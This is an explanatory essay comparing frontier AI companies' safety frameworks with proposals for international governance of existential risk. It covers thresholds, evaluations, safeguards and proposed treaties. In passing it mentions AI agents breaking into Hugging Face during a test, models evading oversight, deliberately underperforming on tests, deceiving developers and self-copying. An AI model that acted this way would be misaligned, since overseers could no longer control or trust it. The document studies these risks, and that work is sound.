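# Whether AI companies' safety practices can serve as models for international governance of existential risk

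## What AI companies do for safety, and what an international body would have to do

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Experts disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) poses one. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, nevertheless prepare for the possibility of a model doing harm on a very large scale. They test new models for dangerous abilities, attack their own protections to find weak points, and publish safety frameworks, which are sets of rules for when they may train or release a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two of the best known.

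An AI company's safety framework covers only that company, but a badly handled model could cause harm in any country. Policymakers, researchers and some company leaders have therefore proposed international bodies to manage the gravest risks from AI. People disagree about how much of the companies' existing practice such a body could adopt. Some see company practice as the beginning of an international system. Others would keep the companies' methods but give the decisions to public authorities, and still others think company practice is the wrong place to start. Each view depends on assumptions about what the companies do and what an international body is for.

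### A safety framework, step by step

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) governs models from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The first version dates from May 2024, version 3 from September 2025, and version 3.1 from 17 April 2026. Google also publishes reports on how particular models fared under the framework. For example, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies version 3 to a model from November 2025.

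Google first identified four areas in which it thinks future models could do severe harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation, meaning large-scale changes to people's beliefs and behaviour; and a combined area for models that speed up AI research or are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their operators did not intend. Within each area, staff build threat models, which describe in detail how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. For cyberattacks, Google studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the past fifteen years, split each into seven phases, and asked one or two specialists per case what each phase cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. It did not make similar estimates for AI research because it considered the scenarios too abstract and too new, so it set those thresholds by overall judgment.

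A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that requires set protections or a halt once a model reaches it. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the paths its staff have analysed. A model reaches the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. It reaches the highest level for AI research if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

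The April 2026 revision added a tier beneath some of these, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. One tracked level covers CBRN weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it is good enough at recognising its own circumstances and evading basic oversight that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". The stealth level and the one for automated AI research bear most directly on existential risk, because both concern people losing control of AI. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the new tier but found the definition of the stealth level vague and pointed out that the framework does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

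The next practice is evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. Google runs a full round of tests before a new model's first general release outside the company, and repeats it for later versions only if they show a material gain in ability. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing time that a determined user might supply, because a model tested without them can look weaker than it is. Each critical level also has an alert threshold slightly below it, in case a model reaches the critical level before the next round of tests.

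In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer set end to end. These results put it above the alert threshold but, in Google's judgment, below the critical level. For CBRN weapons, the company used multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model or its protections to find failures before others do. Specialists worked through an attack scenario stage by stage, trying to get more from the model than a web search would give, and found that it mostly saved them time. Outside groups designed and ran their own tests on a slightly earlier version of the model and reached similar conclusions. Google acknowledged that such tests are a very uncertain way to estimate actual harm, so it also considered early results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices doing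 laboratory work with a language model's help against novices who had only the internet.

Whether a model crosses a safety threshold depends on how the company defines the threshold as well as on test scores. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the CBRN alert threshold, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Google then revised the framework. Under the new definitions, Gemini 3 Pro fell below the alert threshold, although it did better than its predecessor on a benchmark of biology questions. Google said it changed the definitions to follow real-world harm more closely. That may well be right, but Google was redefining a threshold that its own models had to stay below.

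When a model nears or crosses a threshold, staff add safeguards to keep a dangerous ability from being misused, stolen or exercised by the model itself. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what people do with it, verify users, suspend accounts and pay outsiders who report ways round the protections. Other safeguards protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the refusals. Using a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND, Google recommends a strengthened level 2 for the misuse thresholds, level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research and level 4 for one that automates it. Staff then red-team the safeguards as well as the model. If the model has reached a critical level, they must also write a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, set out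 so that others can assess it.

Google sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk. It weighs how well the safeguards stood up to attack, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rival models already offer. The reasoning for the last factor is that if a competitor's equally capable model has weak protections, one more such model adds little risk. For the misuse thresholds, the safeguards review covers release outside the company but not internal use. For models that do advanced AI research, the review also covers large internal deployments, because these can pose a risk too, as Flynn, King and Dragan explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Further training of a model at a critical level depends only on how well the company protects the weights.

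A company can also release a model only to some people. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google announced on 30 September 2026 that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. Cybersecurity defenders got it first, as Riley reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026).

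Reporting is the last step. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared in October and covers threat models, threshold assessments, outside tests and attacks on the safeguards, as well as whether the model notices that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Google's commitment to inform governments is looser. It "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and Google itself judges whether this has happened.

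### What other companies promise, and who decides

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and later compared those of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found nine elements that recur:

| Element | Companies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
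| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

The rarest promise is the one on which the thresholds depend, since a threshold offers little protection if the test underestimates the model.

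The companies' frameworks also cover different risks. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Fewer frameworks cover models that copy themselves across servers or deceive their developers. Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Cohere's is largely about harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination. Anyone drafting international rules on existential risk from these documents would find much more about people misusing AI than about people losing control of it.

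Companies' thresholds vary just as much in precision. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave room for judgment, while xAI uses numerical ones. xAI will release a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The MASK limit shows that an exact threshold can still be lax.

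Company employees write the threat models, build and run the tests, develop the safeguards, bring in outside testers and assemble the case for or against release. Their role is mostly advisory. At OpenAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an internal advisory group approves the threat models, judges whether the safeguards suffice and can recommend stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can therefore overrule the group. Under Anthropic's policy in force in December 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures when the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately.

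Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and describes its governance structure in a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that paragraph for not saying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google's own framework is nearly as brief about external assessors, the outside people or bodies that test a company's models or check whether it follows its rules. Google involves them as needed or where appropriate, and the decision stays inside the company.

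Google acknowledges in the same document that its protections would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar ones, and that the whole field must adopt the security level for automated AI research. No company can bring that about through its own framework.

### What an international body might do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies tasks that might call for an international institution. Its eleven authors included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper lists eight functions: supporting safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, distributing access to it, setting standards, helping others to meet them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computer chips. It then groups these into four hypothetical institutions, each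 with precedents.

A Commission on Frontier AI would do roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does, bringing experts together to establish what is known. Its job would be harder because less is known. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and there was no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI. Governments would also have an interest in the commission's conclusions, so its scientists would need protection from government influence.

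An AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and access to advanced models. It might struggle to get that access, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the models. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that could not otherwise obtain it, much as Gavi does with vaccines. Membership might also be a reward for states that accept safety rules. However, sharing the technology could also spread its dangerous uses.

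The remaining institution, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would do most of what people mean by governing existential risk. It would set standards, help states apply them and possibly check that they do. Ho and colleagues describe checks that vary in how intrusive they are. In the mildest, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, go further. They examine whether a country has adopted good regulations and in some cases whether it enforces them. In the most intrusive checks, inspectors would look for large data centres and enter them, partly by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) nuclear safeguards inspections. Agreement gets harder to reach as the checks become more intrusive.

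A state might submit to international oversight because it shares the fear of the risk or because it wants something in return. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on membership, or barring imports of AI from uncertified countries, in the way that states close their airports to flights from places without ICAO certification. It would be harder to get states to agree to limits on what they develop themselves, because each would worry that others were cheating in secret and that inspectors would learn its secrets. Verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is complying without relying on its word, was difficult to negotiate for chemical weapons, and the attempt failed for biological weapons.

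The same paper also marks which functions serve which purpose. Standards and help with applying them get a plain "yes" for making AI development safe, but a "no" for managing rivalry between states. Only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs get a "yes" for managing rivalry.

### Where the two lists meet

| What an international body might do | Closest company practice | Where the company practice stops |
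|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | Threat models, published test reports | Each company assesses its own models by its own definitions |
| Set standards | Capability thresholds, security levels | The company can revise them, and no one else need follow them |
| Help others meet standards | Industry forums, sharing of methods | Help reaches those who want it |
| Inspect and certify a willing party | Evaluations, red-teaming, external assessors | The company chooses the assessors and weighs their findings |
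| Inspect an unwilling party | None | A company has no right to enter a rival's or a state's data centre |
| Enforce a limit | Withholding or halting its own model | The limit covers that company alone |
| Punish a breach | None | A framework by itself carries no penalty for the company that breaks it |
| Bind a state | None | A company cannot make commitments on a government's behalf |
| Control chips and other inputs | Guarding its own model weights | Other developers' supplies lie beyond its reach |
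| Run joint safety research | In-house research, jointly funded trials | Access to a model depends on its owner |
| Share access | Release to selected users | The company selects them |

Companies have made good progress on the technical side of safety work but have almost nothing to offer on compelling others to comply. They can hardly be faulted for this, since no firm could claim the power to search another firm or sanction a government. But the functions they lack are close to those that Ho and colleagues thought necessary where states compete, and with existential risk, one determined holdout might be enough to defeat everyone else's caution. Company experience could still help international inspectors decide which tests to run, but it would not help them gain access.

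### Precedent, component and template

People who call company practice a "model" for international governance may mean that it is a precedent proving something can be done, a component others can reuse, or a template for others to copy whole.

The Gemini 3 Pro report is a good precedent for testing a commercial model for dangerous abilities before release. Even if the tests were imperfect, the report shows that a company can run them and publish the results. But Google had complete access to its own model and did not need another company's cooperation, so its success is weak evidence that an inspector could do the same at a reluctant company.

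Treating a practice as a component of international governance is a stronger claim, because the practice has to work outside the companies that now use it. Red-teaming methods and the RAND security levels seem transferable. Google's threshold for automated AI research seems less transferable, because it refers to the work of Google's own research teams, and Google judges where it stands partly from private knowledge of its progress. Before applying the threshold to other developers, a regulator would have to rewrite the definition and obtain the same kind of information from each of them.

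METR (2025) has published a template safety framework for AI companies, written in a developer's voice and referring to "our commitments". An international template based on it would carry over, along with the tests, the developer's discretion to revise thresholds, choose assessors and make the final decisions.

Much of the dispute over company practice depends on which of these a speaker has in mind. Showing that a chief executive can overrule the safety staff weakens the case for using company practice as a template, but not the case for reusing the tests. The existence of the tests sets a precedent, but it doesn't establish that they detect the danger or that any state would let a foreigner run them. Some provisions would also have a different effect in a treaty. Google's framework allows weaker security for a model if comparable public models already have weaker security. That is understandable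 in a firm with competitors, but in a treaty the same clause would let the least careful party set the standard for the rest.

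## The view that company practice is the first step towards international rules

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is an early and unusually direct statement of this view. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's founders, expected that AI far more capable than people would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This international authority could inspect the systems of any project above a set level of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how the project deployed its models. Companies would start by voluntarily adopting "elements of what such an agency might one day require". Individual countries would then implement them, as a step towards the international authority.

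The founders wanted companies to work out what a future inspector would ask for and start doing it early as a rehearsal, rather than have the agency copy whatever companies were already doing. Most later versions of the view reverse this order, proposing that governments build on the safety frameworks that now exist.

The proposal was also narrow. The authority would deal with existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say, and developers of weaker models would need no licences or audits. The proposal also assumed that development would continue. The founders thought that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. People who think development can be stopped have much less reason to start from the companies' rules for continuing it.

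### Why start with the companies

Supporters of this view argue that the companies have the expertise, that rules improve with use, that negotiators need something definite to agree on, and that voluntary adoption of a rule shows companies can afford to follow it.

The claim about expertise is strong for anything that depends on knowing the model. A developer employs the people who trained it and know how to get its best performance in a test. A new public body would struggle even to decide which tests were worth running. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, therefore proposed in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers help a new standards body write its first tests. He wanted the body later to write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not tune their models to them. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026)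 similarly advises governments that they need not build the capacity to test models "from scratch".

But companies do not have all the expertise. They probably know more than governments about what a model can do, but less about what an attacker could do with it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US law, OpenAI acknowledged that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons knowledge that no private firm can match. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI also credits tests by the US and British AI safety institutes with concrete improvements to its systems.

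Some history supports the claim that rules improve with use. Until late 2023 hardly anyone had discussed tying particular protections to particular AI abilities, so diplomats drafting a treaty that year would have had little to draw on. Google's first framework, from 2024, left staff to choose protections case by case, whereas the current version recommends a security level for each kind of threshold. A treaty would have been much harder to revise. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing early versions and improving them, because slower methods might not keep pace with AI.

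Companies that try out a rule learn whether its tests are practical, what they cost and where staff disagree about the results. They learn much less about whether the rule would prevent a catastrophe, because nobody can let one happen to test the rule.

Negotiators might also find it easier to agree on a test than on a principle. OpenAI has said that a report on a frontier model should disclose which system the testers examined, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. Governments that disagree about the danger could still accept a common form for reporting it. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. Companies are further from agreement on the substance of their rules. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* urged frontier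 developers to agree on shared safety principles, but the twelve frameworks that METR compared differ so much that diplomats would have to choose among several practices.

Voluntary adoption is also evidence that companies can afford a safety practice. In June 2026 OpenAI said it would let the US government review its models before release under a voluntary executive order (Dent 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Once a leading company has accepted such a review, its competitors can hardly tell legislators that a similar review would ruin them. So far, however, the companies have accepted only a delay with an end date. Hassabis proposed a review of up to 30 days. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if the government missed a legal deadline for testing it. A rule against existential risk might require an indefinite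 halt, which a company may be unable to afford even if it can afford to wait a month.

### If-then commitments

These arguments help little if people cannot agree that there is a serious risk. Karnofsky, who had worked with METR in 2023 on the ideas behind company safety frameworks, described a kind of rule meant for that situation in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer will delay release or further development until the protections are in place.

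Karnofsky's main example of an if-then commitment concerns weapons of mass destruction. The commitment applies if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky calls this threshold a tripwire. He pictures someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. Once a model crosses the tripwire, its developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

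Nobody can run the ideal test, which would have novices try to build the weapon. Karnofsky's substitutes include written questions and laboratory trials with novices, both of which Google later drew on for Gemini 3 Pro. He also suggests having human experts play the part of a future AI to show where advice helps most. Written questions are the cheapest and most common substitute. They are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

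People with opposite expectations might both accept such a rule, because it requires the protections only if a model reaches the tripwire. Suppose testing costs *t*, the protections would cost *c*, and someone puts the probability that a model will reach the tripwire in the next few years at *p*. That person expects the commitment to cost *t* + *pc*. A sceptic who puts *p* at 0.01 expects to pay little more than the cost of the tests, while someone who puts *p* at 0.9 expects to get the protections soon. They can sign the same text without settling who is right, and in principle two governments could do the same.

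The bargain only bridges disagreement about *p*. It does not address the concerns of people who distrust the tests or think the protections are too weak, and Karnofsky accepts that those who consider the danger huge and imminent may never find the framework cautious enough. Once a model reaches the tripwire, *p* is 1 for everybody, and the sceptic must bear the whole of *c*. Signatories who gave up little by agreeing to the commitment then have a reason to dispute the test result, just when the commitment starts to matter.

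Karnofsky did not expect goodwill to solve this. He wrote that voluntary commitments would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that developers should face stricter rules than they would write for themselves. He expected the framework to need regulation and probably international coordination as well. In the meantime he would let companies include an escape clause, under which they could drop their commitments if a developer without any was close to building a more capable model. For a volunteer that is a reasonable precaution, but it means that the voluntary stage holds only while all the leading developers take part. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

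He also sketched a timetable, published in September 2024. For one or two years, companies, governments and civil society groups would publish commitments and learn from them. Formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might be possible "as soon as two or so years" later. On 9 September 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory rules, arguing that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

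### Access to models and markets as leverage

By then company leaders had begun taking their own plans to heads of government. On 17 June 2026 Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had lunch with Donald Trump and other leaders at the G7 summit in Évian, France. They discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, that would set standards for advanced models. The idea was Altman's, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). OpenAI's Lehane told reporters afterwards that countries and companies had been "coalescing" around it. According to OpenAI, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, likened it to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up after the financial crisis and which he once chaired.

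Altman described the forum in the *Financial Times* two weeks later. It would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He also wanted it to restrain the laboratories, including OpenAI, when commercial pressure pushed them to race unsafely. He modelled it on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA.

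In this plan, access to AI gives governments a reason to obey. Other governments had seen how much that access could matter a week before the lunch, when the Trump administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. But if Washington can withdraw a model by order, the forum can promise only the access that Washington allows. Access also offers little incentive to a country that can build frontier models itself. Altman pointed out that the IAEA operated while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, but Lehane described the forum as a place for "democratic countries" to work together, which would leave out China. SiliconANGLE also noted that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant but can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

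Hassabis would begin with the United States, which would create a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under federal supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the AI industry would provide most of its funding. The body would choose and regularly update a set of benchmarks, and any model above the threshold scores would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first share these models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass their guardrails.

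Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The rule could apply to models from any country, whether or not their weights were public. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

A market rule of this kend would affect foreign companies without a treaty, since a developer in Paris or Hangzhou that wanted American customers would have to submit its model. It would not cover a developer that sold only elsewhere or kept a powerful model for its own research. The power to coordinate a slowdown might cover models kept for research, but Hassabis does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or what would happen to a laboratory that refused. Internationally, he offers mainly a hope that the American body would be a "strong starting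 point" for shared standards and would "ideally" prompt other countries to reach a consensus.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared these plans with Amodei's proposal for a federal agency modelled on the US aviation regulator. It reported that critics fear the rules would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a certification process. This concern applies to all the proposals. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academics whose models fall below the frontier, but small developers would lose that protection if they caught up.

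### Shared measurements, national decisions

OpenAI's next proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, would require less of other countries. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead them in writing technical standards for frontier models, and especially for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of building their successors. The work would run through CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, together with national industry bodies and the safety institutes of ten other countries, including Kenya and Japan. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*), and each government would decide whether to put them into its own law.

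The standards would cover three areas:

- **Progress towards self-improvement:** how to measure it, including how much research AI systems carry out on their own inside a company.
- **Human oversight:** among other things, which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person.
- **Incidents:** how to classify, track and report them on a common scale of severity.

This list addresses the danger of people losing control of AI more closely than Hassabis's market test does, because it covers work inside a company before any release. It also shows company practice moving fairly directly to the international level. Earlier that month Lehane had written that OpenAI was developing a framework for reporting incidents in which its own models acted against human intent, and that he hoped it would inform federal rules. OpenAI had experienced such an incident in July, when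 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. According to Curi (2026), in *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks*, OpenAI wanted the incident standards to cover test settings as well as real-world use. American and Chinese officials had just discussed warning each other of serious AI incidents. A common scale would help them do so, although China was not among the ten countries whose institutes OpenAI proposed to build on.

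Two days later Altman addressed the UN Security Council. He asked for common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported. He also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Nothing in the written proposal would give another country the means to enforce that. A government could read a worrying measurement from a foreign laboratory and have no right to do anything about it. (In November OpenAI went on to propose shared limits on how capable AI should become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.)

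Microsoft's plan of December 2026 gives much more power to national governments. Governments would build on industry's emerging standards and practices while "retaining authority over requirements, oversight, and consequential decisions". Developers of the most advanced models would have to submit them for government testing before release. New laws would also let officials respond in stages. They could first demand more information or stronger safeguards, then, if necessary, restrict computing power or place a capability under stronger public control. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft wants officials to have the power by mid-2027 to halt the release of a frontier model.

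Microsoft proposes that countries use compatible tests, set common qualifications for evaluators and hold joint exercises. Countries with equivalent methods could accept each other's results, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test in every market. Governments would also agree on minimum checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power, and on channels for warning one another about severe incidents. These measures are practical and much of the material for them already exists, but none would let one government stop a model that another had approved.

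### How much reaches the international level

| Proposal | What the international level would get | What company practice serves as |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Power to inspect, audit, test and restrict deployment | Precedent: companies show that the requirements are workable |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | Probably some coordination, in a form left open | Component: the if-then rule and its tests |
| Altman's forum, July 2026 | Standards, analysis of risks, control over access | Little; the design comes from aviation, finance and the IAEA |
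| Hassabis, July 2026 | A starting point for shared standards | Component: developers help write the first tests |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Technical standards that governments may decline | Component: measurements and incident reports |
| Microsoft, December 2026 | Compatible tests, mutual recognition, incident channels | Component: industry standards under public authority |

None of these proposals uses a company's safety framework as a template. Hassabis comes closest to offering one, but he would have other countries start from a new American institution. The view therefore depends mainly on whether the companies' tests are good.

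Supporters of this view also agree that companies cannot manage the risk voluntarily. OpenAI wrote in its June blueprint that the world needs more than "voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in December that voluntary disclosure requirements were not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) opens with the company's warning that "The AI sector will not save itself". So supporters disagree about what follows the voluntary stage, and how soon.

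The proposals give fairly clear conditions for moving from voluntary practice to national law. Karnofsky would wait until the practices were mature enough for formal standards, and Hassabis until the tests had proved reliable. OpenAI, in its blueprint, would wait until CAISI had the staff and skill to evaluate every leading model. Even then, OpenAI would let CAISI only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model.

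The move from national law to international rules has no such conditions. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) described a path from American states to Congress to a global framework, and wrote that the United States could lead the last stage "if each builds on the other". OpenAI's blueprint more definitely suggests that the network of safety institutes could, over time, develop the shared methods and mutual confidence that governments need to check whether others are applying agreed safeguards. If that happened, modest technical standards would have been a sensible first step towards verification. But governments would still have to agree on the safeguards, and nearly all these plans rely on the United States to bring them together. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that, the day before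 Altman spoke at the Security Council, Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. That position rules out the inspecting authority that OpenAI's founders described in 2023, but it is compatible with standards that each country may decline.

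## The view that the methods can be kept but the decisions must move to public bodies

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at that level can break into many well-defended systems without human help, and the company must halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that the model had reached that level and described stronger safeguards for its release. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had written the threshold, judged the test results and chosen the safeguards.

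Some people would keep the companies' tests but think no company should make all the decisions about its own model. They want a public body to set the threshold and have the power to refuse a release. Independent testers would run the tests, and many people who hold this view would require the developer to show that the model is safe, rather than require others to show that it is dangerous. OpenAI's account of its own framework gives this view some support. The company wrote the framework to plan "what our company would do" as dangerous abilities emerged, a much smaller job than writing a rule for everyone.

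### National agencies, the G7 or a treaty

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed giving the decisions to national governments. Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify American aircraft. A qualified third party would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Based on the results, the government could block or reverse a release.

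Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training computation. The rules would apply only to companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A covered company would still write its own safety framework and run its own tests, but an independent evaluator would read its unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. Companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, so the agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

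Anthropic was less sure how a government should intervene, and offered several options. Under one, "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. These include a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. That would make political favouritism harder, but it would also leave the most important judgement to the evaluator. An official with secret intelligence about a model could do nothing if the evaluator disagreed. The proposed remedies are fines and limits on deployment, so the agency could not stop a company from training a model.

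Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) pointed out that the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models a day after the essay appeared. He wanted such a power to come with tests and protections against arbitrary decisions, but no law yet required either.

Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to adopt compatible standards, with "each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs". Decisions would pass from companies to national governments, but not to an international body.

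At the G7, company leaders proposed a forum for setting AI standards. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, advised governments to accept the offer, provided that they and civil society help write the standards and that someone can enforce them. As examples of enforcement, he cited the Financial Action Task Force, which blacklists countries that break its rules, and the Basel banking rules, which national regulators enforce.

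Wheeler also distinguished technical standards, which industry usually controls, from "behavioral standards" for how companies conduct themselves. If the G7 settled only technical matters, he argued, companies would escape conflicting national rules and governments would merely appear to have acted. His examples concern competition, such as whether outside developers can access models and computing power. Such standards would do little to prevent extinction, and he does not say who would enforce an AI standard. But his first condition applies to existential risk as much as to competition, since the people who would bear the risk have no seat on a company's safety committee.

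The most ambitious of these plans is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed after reviewing earlier schemes. It works in four steps:

1. AI safety institutes in the member states agree on an amount of training computation above which the treaty applies, and revise it as training becomes more efficient. (Earlier proposals put this first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.)
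2. The institutes or other public bodies evaluate and red-team each model above the threshold while its developer is still building it. They get access to its inner workings, which an ordinary user never sees.
3. The developer must convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable, possibly with a safety case. Accredited private firms can check its security and management.
4. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the member states must make sure that development pauses.

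The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if the United States and China both joined. Because testing happens during development, an institute could catch a model that was dangerous to its own makers before any release. But an institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country, so other members would have to trust its findings, as Chinese officials would with an American institute's verdict on an American model. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion of such findings.

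### The burden of proof

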